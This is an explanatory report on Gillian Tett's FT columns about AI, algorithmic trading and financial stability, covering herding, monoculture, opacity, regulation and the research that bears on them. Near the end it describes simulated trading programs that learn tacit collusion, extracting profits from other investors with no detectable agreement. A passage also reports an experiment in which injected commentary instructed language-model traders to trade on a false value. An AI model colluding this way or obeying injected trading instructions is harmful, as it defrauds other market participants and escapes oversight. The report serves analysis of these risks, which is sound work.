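# Gillian Tett's Financial Times columns on AI in finance and market stability

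## Who Gillian Tett is and what she has written on machines in finance

Gillian Tett (born 1967) is a British journalist and author who writes a weekly column for the Financial Times (FT). She trained as a social anthropologist and became known for her reporting on the credit markets before the 2008 financial crisis. Since October 2023 she has also been provost, or head, of King's College, Cambridge. She has written repeatedly about what happens to markets when computers take over work that traders, analysts and bankers used to do. She wrote about automated share trading in 2015, about ChatGPT in 2023, and twice in 2026 about how banks now use AI and how attackers might. In much of this work, she worries that similar machines may all do the same thing at once, and that the people responsible for markets may not understand why.

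### Career and method

Tett did her doctoral fieldwork in Soviet Tajikistan and defended her Cambridge thesis, *Ambiguous Alliances: Marriage and Identity in a Muslim Village in Soviet Tajikistan*, in 1996. *Great tragedy of anthropology*, an interview with her in the Journal of Cultural Economy, counts her among the most influential anthropologists of the day, though few people know her as one. She was already a journalist when she defended her thesis, having joined the FT in 1993. *Gillian Tett*, a short biography from the Milken Institute, lists her subsequent posts as reporter in Russia and Brussels, Tokyo bureau chief, deputy editor of the Lex column of financial commentary, capital markets editor, and US managing editor from 2013 to 2019.

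Tett connected her two careers at an investment banking conference in 2005. *Tribal knowledge* (Belton, 2022) reports that she realised there that the bankers were as tribal in their behaviour as the mountain people of Central Asia. Over the next two years she studied the bank J.P. Morgan as an ethnographer would, and in 2006 and 2007 she wrote a series of FT articles about securitisation (bundling loans together and selling slices of the bundle) and credit derivatives (contracts that pass the risk of a loan going bad to someone else for a fee). She also questioned the credit rating agencies, whose grades the buyers relied on. Her book *Fool's Gold* (2009) tells the story of the bankers who developed these products and of the collapse that followed. *Anthropologist* (lorenz, 2008), a post on a blog about anthropology in the news, quotes Tett as saying that bankers usually reacted to her background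 with either horror at what she might not know about finance or disbelief that anyone would spend years on "Tajik goat-herders".

Her method comes from that period. An anthropologist in a village watches what people do, asks which customs they take for granted, and notices the subjects nobody discusses. Tett does the same with financiers. In *Silos and silences* (Tett, 2010), an article for the Banque de France, she asks why so few people saw the danger in complex credit before 2007. She argues that outsiders such as journalists and politicians found the subject too technical to be interesting, while the specialists worked in silos, so each saw one part of the credit business and nobody saw the whole. These causes are more mundane than the bad economic theory or cover-up by bankers that other observers blamed. In *‘An Anthropologist on Wall Street’*, an interview with the Society for Cultural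 Anthropology, she describes anthropology as an attempt to "connect up the dots", which she says bankers and bureaucrats are too busy to do. She later applied the idea to technology in a Z/Yen talk, *Why AI Needs Another "AI"*, where the second "AI" stands for "Anthropology Intelligence".

This way of working is well suited to finding risks that fall between departments. A bank's technologists know the software, its traders know the market and its lawyers know the rules, so they may all miss a fault that takes all three kinds of knowledge to see. The approach is much less useful for measuring how large such a risk is, because a newspaper column of under a thousand words has room for a pattern, a few figures and a conversation with somebody senior, but seldom for a test of whether the pattern holds. Tett was right about credit derivatives, which is a good reason to read her columns on AI,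 but it is not evidence that she is right about AI.

### The terms

Six terms recur in the columns and in the research that bears on them.

A base model, also called a foundation model, is a large general-purpose AI model on which many firms build their own tools. A bank that wants software to interpret central-bank statements can rent a model from a company such as OpenAI and adapt it instead of training one from scratch. When many firms depend on the same few models, data sources or suppliers, they form a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant in a field of identical wheat can kill them all. Similarly, firms that use the same model are all exposed to its faults.

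Herding means that many market participants make the same trade at the same time, whether or not they are imitating one another. Vereckey, in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes it as people responding similarly because they rely on the same information. For example, two unconnected funds will herd if they both sell based on the same model's output.

Procyclicality is the tendency of a system to reinforce market swings. Suppose a fund has 100 of its own money, borrows another 100, and has a rule that its investments may never exceed twice its own money. It holds 200 in shares. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the shares are worth 180, the debt is still 100, and the fund's own money is down to 80. The rule now allows only 160 in shares, so the fund must sell 20. One fund selling 20 does not move prices, but a thousand funds with the same rule push prices down again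 and must then sell more, even though none of them has made a mistake. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Jon Danielsson (2026) of the London School of Economics connects this with monoculture, writing that shared models align beliefs and actions and so amplify procyclicality, whereas human beings differ more from one another, which steadies the market.

A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices, often followed by a rebound within minutes, in which automated trading plays a part. The best-known one hit Wall Street on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of large American companies fell almost 1,000 points within minutes, according to *Risks around AI and algorithmic convergence are causing ‘regulatory gaps’* (2024), an article from the central banking think tank OMFIF. The index then recovered.

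Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some firms, or in infrastructure they share, spreads to the whole financial system. People who write about computers and markets often confuse it with a flash crash. A crash that quickly reverses may cost some investors a lot of money without harming the system. It becomes systemic if, say, the losses bankrupt a firm that owes money to many others.

### The columns

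Four of Tett's columns deal directly with the subject.

- August 2015, "Welcome to a wild world of robot investing". Tett describes a violent Monday on the American stock market and blames it partly on trading programs that behave alike.
- April 2023, "The dangers of letting AI loose on finance". Tett takes up three risks from a 2020 paper by Lily Bailey and Gary Gensler, who by 2023 was chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, and applies them to generative AI such as ChatGPT.
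- May 2026, "Humans still matter more than AI in finance". Tett finds that AI has so far brought finance neither the profits its enthusiasts promised nor the disaster others feared, and argues that human judgement will decide what it does bring.
- September 2026, "How can we tackle AI's financial risks?". Writing during the UN General Assembly in New York, Tett asks whether AI could set off a financial crisis, above all through cyberattacks on markets and other key infrastructure.

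The FT's originals are paywalled, so most people read these columns in other newspapers that buy them or on blogs that repost them. The texts are reliable enough, but the headlines and dates vary. The Irish Times ran the 2023 column on 30 April under its own headline. Today in the Markets reposted it under the FT's headline, *The dangers of letting AI loose on finance*, with Tett's FT email address at the end. The two texts differ only in small details, such as whether a data set is "imbalanced" or "unbalanced".

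The date attached to the May 2026 column is more misleading. The blog that carries Tett's *Humans still matter more than AI in finance* (2026) posted it on 26 May, which a reader could easily take for the publication date. But The Australian Financial Review's version, *Humans Still Matter More Than AI in Finance* (2026), went online on 10 May, so the original appeared no later than that. The difference matters a little because Tett refers to announcements made "this week". For the September column, The Straits Times' *How can we tackle AI's financial risks?* (2026) gives 25 September under Tett's byline.

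Four columns in eleven years is few for a weekly columnist, and there may well be others behind the paywall. None of the four appeared between 2015 and 2023, but her FT colleagues wrote about the subject in those years, and their pieces are sometimes confused with hers. Izabella Kaminska wrote "When AI becomes too big to fail" for Alphaville, the FT's markets blog, on 1 November 2017. It discussed a report on AI by the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors risks to the global financial system. *Systemic risks in the financial sector keep growing* (2017), a blogger's reply from the next day, names her as the writer. In January 2019, Robin Wigglesworth reported in *How Algorithms Changed the Rhythm Of the Markets* (2019) that traditional investors by then accounted for only 10 per cent of American share trading and that markets seemed more prone to abrupt breaks.

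*How to prevent AI from provoking the next financial crisis*, published in the Financial Times later in 2023, could easily be mistaken for Tett's work. Like her columns, it discusses herding and the concentration of power in a few technology companies, refers to the 2020 paper, recalls credit derivatives and warns about "siloed" thinking. It opens with Gensler's forecast that an AI-driven financial crisis within a decade is "nearly unavoidable" unless regulators act. The FT's Chinese edition prints the article without a byline, so it should not be attributed to Tett unless a byline naming her turns up.

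### The 2015 column

Tett's August 2015 column predates the present generation of AI, and its "robots" are mostly trading programs that follow rules written by people. It is still the place to begin, because in it Tett uses a real market fall to explain the mechanism her later warnings build on.

The fall came on Monday 24 August, amid alarm about the Chinese economy. The Dow Jones index plunged by 1,000 points within a few minutes that morning and later rallied. (This was separate from the fall of almost the same size in May 2010.) In *Welcome to a wild world of robot investing*, Tett (2015) was struck more by the behaviour of individual shares. Apple, General Electric and the retailer Home Depot, all among the most solid American companies, swung even more sharply than the index. Some exchange traded funds lost more than 30 per cent. Such a fund holds a basket of shares and trades like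 a share, so its price ought to stay close to the value of the basket, and investors buy it partly because they expect it to be stable.

Tett's explanation starts from high-frequency trading, in which computers place huge numbers of orders at speeds no person could match. By the SEC's estimate, it accounted for more than half of all American share trades. Speed and volume were familiar complaints by 2015, and Tett is more interested in the links between markets. Programmers design these systems to trade across many market segments at once, so a program that cannot buy or sell in one segment quickly moves to another to find liquidity, meaning somebody willing to take the other side of a trade. One program doing this has little effect, but Tett writes that the algorithms are often similar, or are the work of "computer scientists with the same training", and so many of them move at the same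 time. A blockage in one segment can then spread through the rest of the market faster than a person can follow.

The remark about training reflects Tett's background as an anthropologist. Two firms that keep their code secret from each other may still end up with programs that react alike, because the people who wrote them took the same courses and learned the same ideas of what a sensible trade looks like. This is plausible, but Tett offers no evidence for it in the column and gives no measure of how similar the programs were.

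Some financiers told the public not to worry, since people panic too. Tett concedes that American shares lost almost 90 per cent of their value in the three years after the crash of 1929, without any computers involved. She also concedes that computer stampedes tend to be short, and by Tuesday the wild swings had largely died down. Her objection is about who makes and loses money. Douglas Cifu, the head of Virtu, which Tett calls the world's largest high-frequency trader, said that Monday had been one of his firm's most lucrative days ever. Many of those selling exchange traded funds at collapsing prices were, she thinks, "almost certainly retail players", that is, ordinary people trading through a broker. She admits that nobody yet knew precisely who had won and lost. Virtu's profit does not settle the matter, because a firm that earns a little on every trade will do well on any day of frantic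 trading, whether it is making the panic worse or supplying buyers when others have fled.

In the column, regulators seem more puzzled than negligent. Tett expected them to need weeks to work out why the plunge had happened. They had tried to prepare after the 2010 crash, when the New York Stock Exchange introduced new circuit breakers, which briefly halt trading in a share when its price moves too far. Tett suggests that these halts may have added to the panic that Monday. A halted share has no current price, and traders value an exchange traded fund by adding up the prices of the shares inside it. When several of those prices are missing, traders cannot calculate the total, and the fund's price diverges from the value of its holdings. Tett's work on silos would lead one to look for this sort of failure, in which a safeguard that made sense for individual shares did damage because funds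 depended on those shares' prices.

Tett does not call for new rules, writing that "there are no easy solutions." Banks used to smooth out trading by standing ready to buy and sell, but tighter regulation had led them to withdraw in part from that role, and high-frequency traders had filled the gap. Without high-frequency traders, investors of every size would probably pay more to trade. Tett reports that policymakers were trying to make automated trading more transparent and more robust, but she asks for nothing further. Investors wanted more automation, and in the same week the asset manager BlackRock announced that it was buying a "robo-adviser", a service that manages people's savings by computer. Tett ends the column by warning human investors that wild swings are now a central feature of the market.

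The trading industry has a standard reply to writing of this kind. After a flash crash in sterling in October 2016, FIA, a trade body for the futures industry, complained that newspapers and Twitter point at high-frequency trading immediately after every such event. FIA has an interest in the matter, but its complaint has some merit. One of its own examples, the violent move in the Swiss franc in January 2015, began with a human decision, when Switzerland's central bank stopped holding the currency down. Tett's column appeared within days of the fall it describes. She hedges by calling the programs "one reason" for the swing and admitting how little anyone knew. Her last lines are less careful. She writes that "nobody quite understands what the robots are doing to markets" but also that it is "crystal clear" they have made such swings permanent, and it is hard to see how both can be true.

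## Shared models, monoculture and herding

Tett opens her April 2023 column by describing how economists and journalists pick over the wording of every comment a central banker makes, while traders bet on what it means. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had recently given ChatGPT the job of interpreting such comments. They found it better at classifying sentences from Fed statements than other popular methods, including the software many traders used to gauge the mood of media coverage. They still wanted a person to check the results, since ChatGPT could miss nuances that an expert would catch.

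A single hedge fund with such a tool has an edge over its rivals, but Tett is concerned with what happens when they all have it. Gensler asked her, "What if a generative AI model listening to Fedspeak had a hiccup" and the error spread to every program in the market? He also asked what would happen if the whole mortgage market relied on one base model and that model went wrong. Traders would act on a misread statement within seconds and might discover the mistake within the hour, whereas lenders with a faulty mortgage model could approve bad loans for years before anyone noticed.

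### The argument and where it comes from

Tett's argument, in the text that The Irish Times printed, has five steps.

1. A couple of companies will dominate generative AI, along with a rival or two in China.
2. Many financial services will run on those companies' models.
3. A fault in a shared model will therefore reach every service that runs on it, and could "poison the entire system".
4. Even without a fault, systems that optimise on the same measures act alike.
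5. Markets therefore swing further, because selling leads to more selling. Tett credits this point to Mark Carney, the former governor of the Bank of England.

Firms that use the same models could share a fault or act alike. These are separate dangers, so evidence against one does not weaken the case for the other. Both depend on the forecast that finance will come to rely on a few models.

Most of this comes from *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, a 45-page working paper by Gensler and Bailey (2020). Gensler was then teaching at MIT, and Lily Bailey was a student working as his research assistant. Tett's description of the paper as being about generative AI is slightly anachronistic. The paper appeared two years before ChatGPT and is about deep learning, the broader family of pattern-finding techniques that includes ChatGPT.

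Gensler and Bailey expect systemic risk to grow through monocultures, interconnected networks and regulatory gaps, according to a summary from Universität Hamburg (2021). They describe five ways deep learning could contribute to them.

- **Data.** Firms train their models on the same few data sets. Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023) picks out the paper's example of Intercontinental Exchange, which had come to dominate the mortgage-data business by buying other companies.
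- **Model design.** Few people know how to build these models, and they tend to have similar backgrounds. Gensler and Bailey call the affinity among people who trained together the "apprentice effect".
- **Regulation.** Rules about what AI may do could push firms towards the same few approved products. Lightly regulated start-ups may also adopt the technology faster than banks.
- **Algorithmic coordination.** Models at different firms may learn to respond to one another.
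- **User interfaces.** If many firms give their clients much the same chatbot, it could steer savers into or out of a whole class of assets together, as explained by Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*.

Tett reduces this to opacity, concentration risk and regulatory gaps. She treats monoculture as a result of concentration, makes opacity a risk in its own right, and leaves out interconnectedness. In her version, firms act alike because they rent models from the same few suppliers. In the paper, firms that each built their own model could still act alike, because they used the same data or hired people from the same courses. Tett herself had made the point about people's training in 2015, five years before the paper. Leaving out these other causes makes her argument easier to attack, since a critic need only show that there will be many suppliers.

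### What herding covers

Tett defines digital herding as "computers all acting alike", which covers three different situations. Suppose a hundred funds sell bonds a second after the Fed publishes a statement. They may all have used a model that misread it, which is a shared fault. They may all have read it correctly as a sign that interest rates will rise, in which case bond prices ought to fall and the funds have only made them fall sooner. Or a few funds may have sold and the rest copied them. Economists often use the word herding only for imitation. For instance, Hansen and Lee (2026) define it in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* as ignoring one's own information to follow the market.

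In this report's own example, which uses invented numbers, a market has 100 firms, and each sells on 5 per cent of days.

| How the firms decide | Days with at least 20 sellers | Days with at least 50 sellers | Days when all 100 sell | Average sellers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm independently | Less than one in a million | Practically never | Practically never | 5 |
| Two independent models, 50 firms on each | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% | 5 |
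| One model for all | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5 |

With two models, there is a 9.75 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²) that at least one signals a sale and a 0.25 per cent chance (0.05²) that both do. Moving from one model to two roughly doubles the number of days with a sell-off, but on most of those days only half the firms sell. All the firms sell together once in 400 trading days instead of once in 20. With ten independent models serving ten firms each, half the market would sell on the same day about once in sixty years.

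The average is five sellers a day in every row. A firm that looked only at its own trades would see that it sold on one day in twenty, but neither the firm nor a supervisor who inspected firms one at a time could tell which market the firm was in.

The example assumes that all the models are equally good. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper about algorithms in fields such as hiring and lending, warns against arguing from a quick analogy with farming. It finds that the case for diversity holds provided the shared algorithm is no better than each of its rivals. A shared model that made far fewer mistakes might be worth using even if all its users occasionally made the same one. This argument is more persuasive for lending than for trading, where a joint mistake can leave sellers with no buyers.

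### Will there be many models?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued against this view in an October 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI cause a market crash*. He expected the number of base models to rise because AI was in a period of innovation with many start-ups. He also argued that trading firms have good reason to avoid the model everyone else uses, since following it would mean selling into panics. A firm that found its competitors shared a model could work out the model's weaknesses and trade to exploit them.

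Cowen has been right about the number of models. In August 2023 Gensler expected the United States to end up with two or three foundation models, according to Morris and Daniel (2023), in *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. will be the center of future*. By 2026 researchers could choose among many more, and one of the experiments below uses sixteen. But the number available matters less than the number banks use. Gensler kept to his view in a May podcast interview, EconoFact's *On AI in Finance* (2026), saying that the United States and China would probably each have one or two dominant language models on which many financial firms rely.

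Official bodies tend to agree with Gensler about the danger but do not commit to the forecast. ESRB (2025), a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, ranks the difficulty of monitoring AI first among the features that could worsen systemic risk, followed by concentration among a small number of providers and then the uniformity of models. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also lists dependence on a few suppliers as a vulnerability, but notes that it is hard to monitor because data on how firms use AI are limited.

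In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee says that the cost and complexity of generative models favour a few large suppliers, while the wide availability of open-source models works against this concentration. It also warns that many firms could rely on the same open-source components, and that an unknown error in one could cause them all to misprice credit. Open-source models may therefore make banks less dependent on a few suppliers without making the banks less alike.

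The shift of financial services onto these models, the second step in Tett's argument, is less advanced than her column suggests. Gensler told EconoFact that 80 or 90 per cent of the AI in finance is still machine learning of the kind firms used between 2015 and 2020. Firms can share data and designs for such tools, but the tools generally do not run on a rented language model.

Cowen's point about incentives is strong for hedge funds but weak elsewhere. A mortgage lender makes no money from having an unusual credit model, and may prefer one that its regulator already knows. Investors do not always want to differ either. In the 1980s many bought "portfolio insurance", an automated strategy that limits losses by selling as prices fall. Each had a sensible reason to want it, but Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) blames their combined selling for triggering the crash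 of October 1987.

### Are different models really different?

Cowen's objection also depends on the models being independent, as they are in the worked example. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested this independence at MIT in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading situations, varying the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the price gap explained, which left the model's habits, such as how it reacted to a trend or an analyst's opinion. They then measured how closely these habits matched between models.

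The statistic they use shows why matching habits matter. If N traders have habits with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the group's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero because the traders' individual quirks cancel out. The second term does not contain N, so adding traders does not reduce it. Ross and colleagues put this floor at 0.010, against a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging two independent models would also roughly halve the variance, so by this measure a market with any number of different language models is hardly more diverse than the two-model market in the table.

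More capable models also behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Firms are commonly advised to use several vendors, which Hariom Tatsat of Barclays called a "no-brainer" at an Atlanta Fed conference in May 2026. That would help if one vendor's service failed, but these results suggest it may do much less to stop firms making the same trade. The evidence is limited, since seven models make only 21 pairs, each model appears in six of them, and the correlation concerns only the part of a trade that the price gap does not explain.

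In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can give different answers when rewarded for doing so. They asked people and 16 models to name, say, a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some were rewarded for matching another player of the same kind, and others for giving a different answer. When rewarded for matching, copies of the same model agreed 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When rewarded for differing, the copies still agreed 27 per cent of the time and people only 3.5 per cent. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern less strongly.

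The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy, which was to choose something obscure, but the models then gave the same obscure answer. Making their output more random helped, but they still did worse than people. Naming cities is very different from trading, and Cowen was writing about firms choosing models, a choice people still make. Still, the experiment suggests that a firm cannot make its trading distinctive just by telling a popular model to be different.

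The best argument for expecting diversity may be that funds can use different data. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, told the same conference that a single online marketplace offers more than 4,000 alternative data sets, which contain information from outside the usual company accounts and market prices. Two funds with the same algorithm will get different signals if they feed it different data. In the Atlanta Fed's transcript of the session, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), he adds that this depends on fund managers not all choosing the same data. In Tett's example, every fund reads the same Fed statement, so that condition isn't met.

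### Do AI traders copy one another?

The best evidence so far goes against the popular fear that AI traders will imitate one another. Hansen and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, reran a 2009 laboratory experiment in which 32 finance professionals had traded a single asset, this time using language models as the traders. In the simpler version, the asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader could see the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70 per cent of the time. Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models: Llama 3, Nova Pro and two versions of Claude.

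The professionals followed their own signal in 46 per cent of decisions, and the models in 61 per cent. In a second version, where the asset's value might not have changed at all, the professionals did so in 51 per cent of decisions and the models in 97 per cent. In the simpler version, the professionals made the same trade whatever their signal in 19 per cent of decisions. The models did so in 9 per cent, trading against the crowd.

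But the models avoided following the crowd partly by mistake. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that with a bad signal the asset was worth 30, and decided to sell. It had used only its own signal and ignored the information in the earlier trades. With that included, the asset was worth 83 even after a bad signal, so the right decision was to buy, as most of the earlier traders had. Hansen and Lee then gave the models extra guidance on making profitable decisions. With this guidance, the models in the second version of the experiment followed the crowd, where doing so was profitable, in 47 per cent of decisions, compared with 4 per cent for the professionals. A trading firm would surely give its models similar guidance.

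A deeper difficulty in applying the result to Tett is that the experiment provides good evidence about imitation but very little about monoculture. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the paper at a Dallas Fed conference, observed in his slides that almost all the information available to AI is public, and asks in *AI and Financial Stability* what would then count as private information. In the laboratory, each trader received a separate signal, so traders who trusted their signals behaved differently from one another. A hundred copies of a model reading the same Fed statement would in effect all receive the same signal, so they could sell together even while ignoring one another.

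Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT research fellow, described a more alarming simulation at the Atlanta conference. In it, AI traders that watched the whole market and adapted to what they saw began to move in step once they made up about 6 per cent of the market. He called the work "purely experimental" and gave few details of the design, so the figure is too tentative to treat as a finding.

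Kedrosky's example from real markets is more useful. On prediction markets, people can bet on which words an official will say at a press conference. They bet too much on words they have heard of, so always betting "no" made money. Kedrosky said that within about two hours of the Wall Street Journal writing about this strategy, many programs that people had written with AI tools were betting "no" on everything, and the profit disappeared. Cowen could fairly say that competition corrected a mistaken price, but a large number of traders also adopted the same trade within hours.

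### Do markets swing further?

Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market, which gives the clearest test of the last step in Tett's argument. A share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. When the models had sound information, the price followed the true value more closely as models made up more of the market, because they acted alike and were right about the value.

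The researchers then showed every model eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only language models traded, pricing errors reached five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. The test was harsh because the commentary included instructions to trade on the lower figure, and real news is seldom unanimous. Still, it closely resembles the case Gensler asked about, a misread Fed statement, and the result suggests that a shared error can do a lot of damage. Tett's claim that monoculture makes markets swing further is too general. The effect depends on whether the shared reading is right and, as with the leveraged funds described earlier, on whether the sellers are trading with borrowed money.

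The Bank of England's committee takes a similar view, based on judgement rather than experiment. It thinks AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. It also thinks AI could improve firms' risk management and so make forced selling less likely. In April 2025 it found that autonomous trading models did not yet appear to be widely used. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper from October, notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI traders herd more when markets are under stress, which is when herding would matter most.

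### Silicon Valley Bank

Tett cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, a few weeks before her column, as evidence of digital herding. Depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day. She calls the collapse a "horrifying lesson" in how technology can change finance, in this case by intensifying herding.

The bank run does not fit her definition, because the depositors were people and companies run by people. They heard the same alarming news and reached the same conclusion without relying on a shared model, and phones and online banking let them act on it faster. Tett attributes the run to "tech innovation" and never says that AI caused it, but readers could easily think so because the example comes at the end of a column on ChatGPT. The collapse does show that a run can now outpace the people trying to stop it, which would matter even more if software were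 making the withdrawals.

Two studies have since used software to simulate depositors or fund investors. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had language models play fifteen depositors at a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. The bank failed in 77 per cent of simulations. When the depositors could form a coalition and promise one another to stay, it failed in 26 per cent. *Ex Machina*, a working paper listed by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, studied investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. Simple algorithms that learn by trial and error tended to leave together too early, whereas language models held differing beliefs and coordinated less well.

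Fu and colleagues come closest to giving Tett the example she wanted, but they did not test human depositors for comparison, so the 77 per cent does not show that software is more prone to panic than people. They also used the same model for every depositor in a given run. Without a run that mixed several models, their results cannot show whether the bank failed because its depositors shared a model or because withdrawing first is the safe choice for any depositor who expects others to withdraw.

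## Unexplainable decisions, regulators and accountability

Opacity and regulatory gaps, the other two risks in Tett's April 2023 column, make monoculture more dangerous because they reduce the chance that anybody would spot a shared fault before it did damage.

### Opacity

In the text that The Irish Times printed, Tett calls AI tools "utterly mysterious to everyone except their creators". She repeats Gensler and Bailey's point that if nobody can explain a model's results, developers, company boards and regulators all become worse at foreseeing its failures. For example, a bank may find that a lending model predicts defaults well when tested on last year's borrowers. If the bank does not know why, it cannot tell whether the model will still work when interest rates double.

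Tett's exception for the creators is too generous, and it seems inconsistent with the passage she quotes, which includes developers among those who lose foresight. Developers design a neural network and choose how to train it, but the training produces the numbers that determine its output. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, explains that engineers can record a model's inputs and internal activity and still be unable to say reliably why it rejected a loan. Asking the model for its reasons is of limited help, because the answer is another output and may not describe what caused the first.

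Tett mentions one remedy, a proposal by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that the creators and users of AI publish their internal guidelines in a standard form. She calls the idea sensible but thinks it unlikely to happen soon, and she expects that many investors and regulators would struggle to understand what the companies published.

Guidelines record what a company wants its model to do, but the trained model may do something else. A supervisor who read a bank's guidelines would learn what the bank measures and what limits it has set, but not why the bank's model sold bonds on a particular morning.

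### The regulatory gap

Tett describes "regulatory gaps" as a euphemism. She thinks financial supervisors look "ill-equipped to understand AI" and may not even know who is responsible for monitoring it. Training and recruitment could give supervisors the knowledge they lack, but they may need new laws to extend their authority. If a bank rents its model from a technology company, the banking supervisor can inspect the bank but may have no right to inspect the company.

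She adds that there had been "remarkably little public debate" about these issues since 2020. Officials had already set out most of them in the Financial Stability Board's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017). That report warned that finance relied on a small number of outside suppliers, so the failure of one could disrupt many institutions at once, and that many suppliers might fall outside the regulators' remit. It described many models as difficult or impossible to interpret, and noted that firms may overlook this when an opaque model performs better than a clear one. Firms were also training models while markets were calm, which might teach the models little about a crisis. Supervisors might lack the skills to audit any of this.

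None of this strictly contradicts Tett, who was writing about the years after 2020. But it makes the Gensler and Bailey paper look less "prescient" than she suggests, since the Financial Stability Board had published much the same concerns three years earlier. Her word "public" also matters, because few people outside the industry are likely to have read the Board's work, which drew on two workshops with banks, AI firms and technology companies. Outsiders may have found the subject too technical, as Tett thinks they did with credit before 2007.

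### Explanation, authority and liability

When an AI-driven decision moves a market, asking who was accountable can mean asking who can explain the decision, who had the authority to stop it, or who is liable for the losses. The answers can differ. Suppose a fund's trading program sells heavily for ten minutes and prices collapse. The engineers who supplied the program may be the only people able to explain why it sold. The fund's risk manager could have switched it off, and the exchange could have halted trading. The fund may be liable for other investors' losses, or no one may be liable.

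In her 2023 column, Tett discussed explanation and who should be watching, but she proposed no liability rule. In her 2015 column, she touched on the authority to stop trading when discussing circuit breakers. She also asked who had lost money, but not whether anyone should compensate them.

The Financial Stability Board had gone further in a 2017 report. It asked whether a firm that loses heavily through another company's software is solely responsible, or whether regulators and others could pursue the developer. Several regulators held that the regulated firm always remains responsible, which gives firms a good reason not to use software they cannot control. But this only settles who is responsible once someone has been shown to have broken a rule, and the Board foresaw that this could be hard to show. It asked how anyone would prove intent if trading programs interacted in a way that would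 count as collusion between people.

### Two programs that learn not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a simulated market in which this happens. In each round a new asset trades, and two speculators know its true value. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random. Another group of investors trades against the current price and ignores news about the asset's value, as some small investors who follow price charts do. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed which, and then sets the price.

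The speculators face a dilemma, because their own buying raises the price they pay. Suppose an asset is worth 12 more than its usual price, and each unit that a speculator buys raises the price by 1. (These numbers are invented, but they follow the formulas in the paper, leaving out the noise traders.)

| What the speculators do | Units bought | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | 16 | 16 |
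| Both hold back | 3 each | 18 | 18 |
| A holds back, B takes advantage | A 3, B 4.5 | 13.5 | 20.25 |

Both do better by holding back, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. Human traders would probably have to talk to each other to keep this arrangement going, and competition law largely assumes that they must.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each size of order is in each situation. A situation consists of the last round's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After every trade the program updates one entry:

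new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α, set at 0.01, is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profits. The programs choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose whichever order has the highest estimate. They cannot communicate, and their code makes no reference to a rival. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

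In a market with little random trading, the programs' profits settled about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, about 10 per cent higher than under competition. In the example above, each speculator would earn 17.5 instead of 16. The programs reached these higher profits in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was.

When there was little noise trading, the last price showed fairly well whether both programs had held back. The programs learned to place small orders after a moderate price move and large ones after a big move. Large orders cost both programs money, so they worked as a punishment, which faded after about two rounds. To test this, the researchers disturbed the price themselves. The programs ignored a tiny disturbance and reacted about equally strongly to any larger one. When the researchers hid the last price from the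 programs, the extra profit vanished. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for punishment to work, and the programs made extra profits through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". A large order that coincided with a wave of random buying made a heavy loss. The program then gave that order a very low estimate and rarely tried it again, so it never gathered evidence that the loss had been bad luck. If an order did well by luck, the program repeated it until its estimate came back down. Large orders are the most exposed to luck, so both programs ended up avoiding them. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for a round, the other lost money and did not react.

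Each program earned about 54 on average in both markets. In the market with little random trading, nearly all of the programs' profit came from investors who ignored news, who lost about 108. In the market with a lot of random trading, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Collusion also made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

### Is it collusion?

American competition law applies to collusion in securities markets, but in practice investigators look for communication or evidence of a shared intent. If they examined these programs, they would find no messages between them and no instruction to cooperate. Each program's strategy is a table of 46,500 numbers that anybody can read, and the researchers have explained in detail how the numbers came about. It remains unclear whether anyone is liable, even though the decisions can be explained and the firms could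 switch the programs off.

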